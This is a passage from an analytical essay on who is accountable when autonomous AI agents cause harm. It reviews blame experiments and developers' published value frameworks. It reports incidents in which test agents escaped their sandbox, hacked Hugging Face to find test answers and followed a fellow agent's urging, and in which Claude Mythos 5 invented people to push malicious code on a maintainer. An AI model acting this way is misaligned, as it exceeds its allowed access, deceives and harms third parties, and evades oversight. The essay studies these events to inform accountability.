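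In the stories with a developer, the developer had been careless in one of two ways. When Brown ordered the hacking, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, but it released the AI anyway to beat its competitors. When the AI chose the hacking, the developer had not done enough security testing. Experts said such testing could have revealed the problem.

People held both developers highly responsible. The one that had tested too little scored 81.8 for causing the losses, and the AI that carried out the hack scored 73.3, but this difference was not statistically significant. That developer also got significantly more blame than the AI. Participants blamed the company even though they found that the AI had made a deliberate choice, whereas Hart and Honoré thought that people tend to stop looking for causes once they find such a choice.

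Choosing not to know didn't reduce the blame on the developer either. People thought the company that had seen the warning was better able to foresee the hack than the company that had skimped on testing (80.8 against 61.7), but they blamed it no more. This suggests that a laboratory may not avoid blame by never estimating its copies' 1% risk. However, the two stories also differed in what the user had asked for, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the developer's knowledge.

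Adding the developer lowered the user's blame from 49.7 to 36.4 where the AI had chosen the means, but it made no significant difference to the AI's blame. The drop in the user's blame is barely statistically significant, and it comes from comparing two experiments with different participants. The story also changed between experiments so that Brown, the user, left the AI unsupervised while he went shopping, which should have raised his blame. His blame fell anyway, which suggests that a careless company draws blame away from its customers.

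Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame one more without blaming another less. The three ratings in the last story with a developer add up to 187. Yet people still seem to fall partly into the pie fallacy. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado left out the developer and described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The user's blame rating dropped to 28.2, although he had done the same thing as before.

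In the table, no story with a developer had an AI that set its own goal, and no developer intended its AI to do so. Both companies had also broken an obvious rule, so people had an ordinary reason to blame them. The results therefore can't show whether people think deliberately making an AI independent removes its creator's responsibility or adds to it.

A better experiment would describe a single fraud by a single trading copy and vary whether the laboratory intended the copy to choose its own goals and whether it had tested the copy properly. If the laboratory intended the copy to choose its own goals, people should blame it less if ordinary opinion matches the removal claim and more if it matches the increase claim. They might also care only about the testing.

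### Machines that seem to have minds

A company might hope to shift blame to its agent by making it seem more like a person. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) tested this in three studies with stories based on real incidents, such as an AI that labelled photographs of African Americans as gorillas. In the first, 180 people divided responsibility among four parties, giving an average of 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and 8% to the AI. People who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one.

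The other two studies varied how human the AI seemed. In one, some participants read that an AI called Tony was a "fun-loving guy" who played the guitar and could make intentional decisions. These participants gave Tony 10.2% of the responsibility for showing violent videos to a small child, compared with 5.8% for an AI without a personality. The company's share fell from 29.5% to 23.2%. Both differences are weak evidence because they only just reached significance in Joo's one-sided test.

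The remaining study had participants rate the AI's and the company's blame on separate seven-point scales. Blame for the AI rose from 2.4 to 3.0. Blame for the company didn't fall, and its change from 5.6 to 6.0 could easily be chance. So the company benefited only when participants had to make the shares add up to 100%, as jurors may have to do in court.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on how much a friendly description of AI affects blame. In the study, 815 people read several pages about AI. Some texts said that models "think" and "make decisions", while others avoided such language. The humanlike language had little or no effect on whether people held the user, the developer or the AI most responsible for various harms. A text about the dangers of AI did change people's views on AI, so the method could detect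 a shift. These findings may be compatible with Joo's. Joo gave a personality to the machine that did the harm, which is a much stronger cue than a few verbs in an article. Joo also collected the data in early 2022, before most people had talked to a chatbot.

Stuart and Kneer told 513 Americans about Jarvis, who managed potato fields and used a new fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting firm, or a robot that "can make its own decisions". In some versions Jarvis knew about the pollution, and in some a dry season led to many people falling ill.

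Participants thought the act about equally wrong whoever did it, and whether Jarvis knew mattered most. They were about as willing to say that the robot knew as that the employee did, and they didn't choose to say instead that the robot merely "had information" when given that option. They blamed the company about as much as the employee, and the robot somewhat less. Their blame of the company fits List and Pettit's view that an organisation can be blamed in its own right.

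Stuart and Kneer also found, unexpectedly, that people blamed the robot less when its fertiliser made people ill than when rain washed the danger away. They suggest that once somebody has been hurt, people want a culprit who can answer for it, so they blame the machine less and keep looking for a human. If so, a creator can expect more scrutiny as the harm gets worse. But Stuart and Kneer didn't ask participants about the robot's maker or owner, so the experiment can't show where the blame went. The effect was also clear only when the robot knew about the risk.

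Other experiments also suggest that an AI can increase the blame placed on the people around it. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that when a team did something morally wrong, people held a human member more responsible if the other member was an AI than if it was another person. The paper also investigates whether perceived autonomy explains this. If people blame the human because they see the AI as a mere tool, they might shift some of that blame to an AI with its own goals. In research on self-driving cars, some experiments find that people blame the automated driver more than the human one, while others find that they blame it less.

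### Jurors who can't blame the machine

Courts don't let jurors assign legal fault to an AI, so jurors who blame it must assign that share to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in accidents involving AI, such as one in which an AI deleted a business's data. Each juror judged two cases, dividing the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the AI's *deployer* (the company that put it into service). The researchers then explained that an AI isn't a legal person and asked the jurors to divide the fault again without it.

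At first, 36% of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting the data "without checking with anyone first" and put no separate blame on the company, in effect applying the claim that an agent's own goals remove its creator's accountability. Another gave the AI 35% but added that it could act only within limits the deployer had set.

Three jurors in a case about a leaked manuscript began with identical figures, then went different ways:

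| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror who moved the AI's share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror who enlarged every share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror who moved it to the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The last juror assigned the deployer less fault than when the AI could be assigned some. If a jury divided fault this way after a $1 million fraud, our investors would lose $250,000 of their compensation for their own supposed carelessness, instead of $100,000. In the few American states where any fault by the victim bars a claim, they would get nothing in either case.

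In 73% of the judgments that had blamed the AI, jurors didn't give the deployer all of the AI's share, but that figure includes jurors who simply enlarged everyone's share in proportion. Jurors gave the victim or the user more than a proportional share in 27% of these judgments, or about 7% of all the judgments in the study. Some of those jurors may just have changed their minds when asked a second time. But even a small shift can cost a victim a lot of money, and California's ban on pleading that the AI acted autonomously wouldn't necessarily prevent it, because jurors can reach that conclusion without hearing anyone argue it.

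Nguyen and colleagues suggest making careless deployers and users jointly and severally liable, so that the victim could collect from either. That would help when blame shifts from the deployer to a user with no money, but it wouldn't restore what victims lose when blame shifts to them.

They also found almost no connection between how much fault jurors gave the AI and how much of a mind they saw in the AI systems they use every day. This seems to conflict with Joo's results, although Joo asked about the machine in the story rather than everyday AI systems.

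### Asking for a result without asking how

If people blame a user less when the AI chooses the means, users have a reason to leave the means to the AI. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether people cheat more when they can do so without spelling it out. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two, and so on, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it. The share who were honest depended heavily on how they instructed the machine:

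| How the participant reported the rolls | Honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By writing a rule for each number | about 75% |
| By choosing examples to train the machine on | about 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave similar results. The last figure probably exaggerates the effect. The dial had seven settings and only one counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have looked honest 14% of the time. The main findings still held when Köbis and colleagues analyzed the reported numbers instead.

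Even people who had to write every lie into an explicit rule were less honest than people who reported the dice rolls themselves, so delegating to a machine made cheating more common even when the instructions couldn't be vague. Whether people delegate to a machine or to another person seems to matter less. When participants wrote their instructions in ordinary English, they asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked people to, and only slightly more often in a similar experiment about taxes. Machines and people differed more in how often they obeyed: human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, while language models from 2023 and 2024 carried out about 60% in the tax experiment and 95% in the dice experiment. Delegation doesn't always leave other people worse off, though. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models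 in social interactions* reports that players in social games earned about as much when others could secretly hand decisions to a language model, which they did 41% of the time.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about creators, because nobody in them built a machine that chose its own goals. The trading laboratory didn't want fraud, whereas many of the people who turned the dial towards profit presumably knew what they were asking for. But a laboratory can profit from misconduct without requesting it. In another experiment by Köbis and colleagues, people chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, and were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. A laboratory that kept the copies with the best returns and deleted the rest could also end up choosing dishonest agents, without asking how they had made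 their money.

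## What follows for laboratories that build agents

Laboratories publish the values they want their agents to have, which gives outsiders a standard to check them against. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written long documents on the subject, and they want rather different things from their models.

### Two plans for a model's goals

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models on 21 January 2026. Shany describes it as an 84-page document written mainly for Claude (*Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). Anthropic wants Claude to have good personal values and hopes Claude will examine them and come to hold them as its own. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that a model needs to "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules" to show good judgement in new situations.

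Claude isn't free to act on whatever it concludes, though. Its first priority is to avoid undermining human oversight of AI, ahead of ethics. The Decoder reports that Anthropic uses this order for now because current models can make mistakes, not because it thinks oversight ultimately matters more. So Anthropic encourages Claude to have its own values but keeps the power to retrain it. The trading laboratory went further by leaving its copies' final goals open.

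OpenAI's plan leaves less room for a model's own goals. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. Under the Spec, a model may pursue only goals that follow from its instructions and the Spec. It shouldn't treat its own survival, or the collection of credentials and computing power, as an end in itself. OpenAI is therefore trying to build agents that choose means and intermediate goals but not final ones.

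In the constitution, Anthropic calls itself ultimately responsible for Claude, and says that businesses that build on Claude take on responsibility for using it appropriately when they accept its usage policies. It doesn't say which kind of responsibility it means. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has also warned that legal liability for what autonomous AI does is still an open question. These statements are compatible, since a company can accept that it must answer for an agent without knowing what a court would make it pay. But victims would want to know whether they would be compensated, and Anthropic makes them no promises in the constitution, which is addressed to Claude.

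Anthropic also expects to revise the constitution, and admits that some of its current thinking may look "deeply wrong in retrospect". In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi wants Anthropic to promise to consult the latest Claude Opus model about any changes and to say so publicly if it overrides the model's view. This would give the model a say in its own values, though Anthropic would still make the final decision.

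### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It had reduced their safeguards and meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got online anyway, shared what they had found with one another, and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face caught the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

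OpenAI had not invited these agents to choose their own goals, so the case bears only indirectly on creators who do. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the agents as going to great lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal". Its later report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), supports this description, since 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

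Some agents did drift further from their instructions, abandoning their own tasks to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Others refused to join in, and one called the attack on Hugging Face "clearly unethical". This is better evidence than the attack on Scott Shambaugh that current agents can apply moral concepts to their own actions. But another agent recognised that it shouldn't harm real systems, paused, and went ahead when a fellow agent told it to.

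OpenAI accepted that the incident "should never have occurred". It reported that it had not applied all the safeguards its customers get, and that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. In late May, one team had noticed agents using the internet without permission, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't understand how serious this was.

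Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's staff repeatedly said at a security conference that the AI had acted in a way the company "did not intend". The complaint was about carelessness, and nobody had seriously suggested that the company intended what the AI did. As the social scientist Hannes Cools told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards."

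Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that calling the agents "rogue" helps OpenAI build its defence. They count 64 days between the first warning, on 26 May, and the day OpenAI found the last version of the model still running. In between, staff advised that an alert in late June was no reason to stop the tests, and OpenAI restarted them in July after a serious breach of its own systems. The paper also denies that a model's outputs reflect any agency of its own. The timeline is persuasive without that denial, because OpenAI would have to explain why it restarted the tests even if the agents had understood right and wrong as well as any adult.

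A laboratory that sets up a test badly is accountable for what its agent does, even if the agent escaped on its own, just as a circus that leaves the gate open pays for the damage when its elephant chooses to walk out. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* treats the escape and the bad setup as alternatives, and suggests that what OpenAI owes depends on which one happened.

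OpenAI deactivated the main model and notified the owners of other services whose accounts the agents had used. It also paused some of its training, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold in late August. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. TechSpot reports that he wanted computing power to build defences and complete records of what the agents did, rather than legal action. A public interest group did sue, arguing that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

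### Claude Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a similar test on seven models. It deliberately gave them internet access and switched off their developers' safeguards against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* reports that agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

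AISI, the user rather than the creator, accepted a good share of the responsibility. It wrote that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour, and that it had been too slow to reconsider whether giving newer models open internet access was safe. It stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert and worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the people the agent had contacted. Anthropic's first statement admitted little, if anything. It called for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic later investigated the model and called the model's conduct a severe form of dishonesty.

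AISI's decision to allow internet access explains how the agent could reach strangers, but not why it chose to deceive them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went beyond the test in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which AISI had also given internet access, did so in one of 35, or 3%. The numbers are small, and AISI had set up some of the tasks wrongly. Still, a difference between two models in the same test is more likely to come from their makers than from the tester.

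Anthropic has a poor basis for passing any of this accountability on to Mythos 5. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the test in simulation. The model often decided, for bad reasons, that the people it was attacking weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. So it could state the relevant moral fact without acting on it. Nor had it chosen a final goal of its own. AISI thinks it was trying to finish the task and came to deceive people along the way.

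### The same fraud from two laboratories

Neither company set out to build an agent that picks its own final goals, so comparing them can't show whether doing so makes a creator more accountable. The invented cases of the brokerage and the laboratory are more useful. The brokerage gave its 200 traders a fixed and lawful goal, while the laboratory let its 200 copies choose their own goals. Suppose one agent at each steals $1 million this year.

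| | The brokerage | The laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Did it want a fraud? | No | No |
| Frauds it expected this year | 0.2 | 2 |
| Chance of exactly one fraud this year | 16% | 27% |
| What it can still do | Correct the goal or freeze the account | Freeze the account |
| Money needed to cover 99.5% of years | $2 million | $6 million |

*Intention* doesn't count heavily against either, since neither wanted a fraud and the goal that the brokerage chose was a lawful one.

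*Foresight* counts against the laboratory, which expected ten times as many frauds. But the fraud itself is weak evidence of that expectation. If investors didn't know whether a company was the riskier or the safer kind, seeing exactly one fraud in a year would multiply the odds that it was the riskier kind by only about 1.7. To tell which company was reckless, they would need to see what each one knew before the release.

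*Remaining control* affects what an organization is accountable for. The brokerage can still correct its traders, so if it saw warning signs and did nothing, it is more to blame for its supervision than the laboratory, which could only freeze accounts. OpenAI failed in this way during the 64 days, because it could have stopped its agents much earlier. The laboratory deliberately gave up the power to correct its copies, so it has to defend that choice instead.

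*Duties to the agent* may count against the brokerage because, if its traders are moral patients, it has made willing servants. The laboratory avoids that objection, but would find it harder to justify retraining the other 199 copies of its agent after the fraud.

*Ability to pay* does not affect blame, and both companies owe their investors the same $1 million. It does affect whether the release was fair to people who might lose money. The last row of the table assumes that agents go wrong independently and that each fraud costs $1 million. If instead either all the agents cheated or none did, the same 99.5% standard would require the laboratory to hold $200 million and the brokerage to hold nothing, although a joint failure would cost the brokerage's investors just as much.

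If the two companies took equal care in everything else, the laboratory has more to answer for, because it must justify an extra 1.8 frauds a year. This assumes that the brokerage succeeded in fixing its traders' goal. OpenAI's agents sometimes took on goals from one another, though nobody had deliberately trained them to. A company that believes it has fixed its agents' goals, but hasn't checked, may be taking the same risk as the laboratory without knowing it.

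### Measures and what they cost

The Hugging Face case suggests that an executive who signs for the agents before their release also needs the power to stop them and a reliable way to learn about problems. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most serious alerts, the staff on call should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This will sometimes interrupt expensive work unnecessarily.

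Executives may find it harder to make sure they hear bad news. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues report that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised concerns about its internal processes. Whatever the reasons for those dismissals, executives will hear very few warnings from staff who think they could be fired for giving them.

Good records let a laboratory explain what happened, sometimes months later. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth case from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found nothing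 else as serious.

Somebody outside the company should read the records too. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. But their review didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, which is much of what one would need to know to judge the company. Publishing everything, as Delangue wanted, would solve that problem but might also teach attackers a good deal. Records can also be used against the laboratory, because the investors' lawyers will ask first for the 1% estimate that lets it explain its decision.

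Insurance could make a laboratory pay for risk before anyone gets hurt. If an insurer charged only the expected loss, the premium would be $10,000 a year for each of the laboratory's copies and $1,000 a year for each of the brokerage's traders. The laboratory would then have to decide whether open goals were worth an extra $1.8 million a year.

Insurers would find such policies hard to price because they don't know the real risks. AISI saw Mythos 5 misbehave in 21% of runs, but those were hard tasks with the model's safeguards off, and AISI says it can't tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. OpenAI found that in one test, its agents' tendency to attack computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the set-up that ChatGPT uses. An insurer unsure which of those conditions applied might not know whether to charge $10,000 or $100. Lopez (2026) argues in *The OpenAI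 hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that corporate liability doesn't reach agents with no owner. Paying for insurance in advance would still help with these agents, because a policy bought at release could outlast the company that bought it.

*Limits on scope* are easier to get right, because nobody has to know the exact risk. AISI now requires its researchers to justify giving an agent internet access, which used to be standard in its tests of hacking ability. The laboratory could release 20 copies in the first year instead of 200, and expect 0.2 frauds instead of two. It would give up most of its first-year earnings, and it wouldn't learn much from a year without fraud, because 20 copies have an 82% chance of one if each carries a 1% risk and a 98% chance if each carries a 0.1% risk.

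The remaining option is not to build such agents. Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face argued for this in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), the year before the break-in. They hold that the risks to people grow as people hand over more control, and they recommend building agents that people still partly control. Their argument is about control more than final goals, so it might allow a copy that chose its own aims but needed permission for every trade.

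A laboratory that doesn't build independent agents loses whatever only those agents could do. This might matter for scientific research, though nobody has shown that a research agent needs to choose its own final goals rather than just its own experiments.

### The voluntary commitments of 2026

On 29 September 2026, six American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The commitments are voluntary, although Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* quotes the phrase "morally binding". Basu (2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves"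 in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Independent auditors could have asked why OpenAI restarted its tests. Board oversight is weaker than making a named executive responsible, because a board can spread blame as easily as accept it. None of these measures would compensate a victim. They would also cost the brokerage and the laboratory about the same. Insurance would cost the laboratory ten times as much as the brokerage, giving the laboratory a reason to reconsider leaving its copies' goals open.

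### Hiding independence and blaming users

Heavier accountability for independent agents might make laboratories less honest about them. If the law treats "chooses its own goals" as an aggravating feature, a laboratory can describe its copies as tools whose fixed purpose is to find worthwhile investments. It might also stop looking for problems. Many people praised OpenAI's openness about the break-in, but the security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the announcement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", and wrote that if he had committed such a crime, lawyers would have written his press release. The next company may well have lawyers write its announcement.

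Suppose the laboratory privately discovers that a copy has stolen $1 million, and thinks there is a 25% chance that the investors will trace the theft. Disclosing the theft would cost the laboratory $1 million, while concealing it would cost $250,000 on average. To make disclosure cheaper, a court would have to charge more than $4 million for a concealed theft. If audits raised the chance of discovery to 80%, any charge above $1.25 million would be enough. The objection is therefore a good reason to combine heavier accountability with audits and lighter penalties for prompt disclosure, as long as the victims still get their money back.

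If the extra accountability is a premium based on how often agents commit fraud in tests, it is the same whether the laboratory calls them tools or persons. Laboratories then have no reason to argue about the definition of a final goal, but they do have a reason to cheat on the tests, which outside auditors would also have to check for.

Blaming users may be harder to prevent. The laboratory could have each customer pick a copy's first aims from a menu, then say the customer chose them. A customer who asks for fraud should be held responsible for asking, but the customer didn't give the copy its tendency to cheat, just as AISI didn't give Mythos 5 its willingness to invent fake people. Joint and several liability would give the laboratory less to gain from blaming a customer with no money, but customers might then take less care, knowing that victims will sue the richer party.

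In July, critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating its agents' independence. A laboratory has a reason to exaggerate if people think an agent's independence excuses its creator. If people think independence alone makes the creator guilty, the laboratory has a reason to hide it instead. It has much less reason to do either if it must answer for the risk it took and the precautions it skipped.
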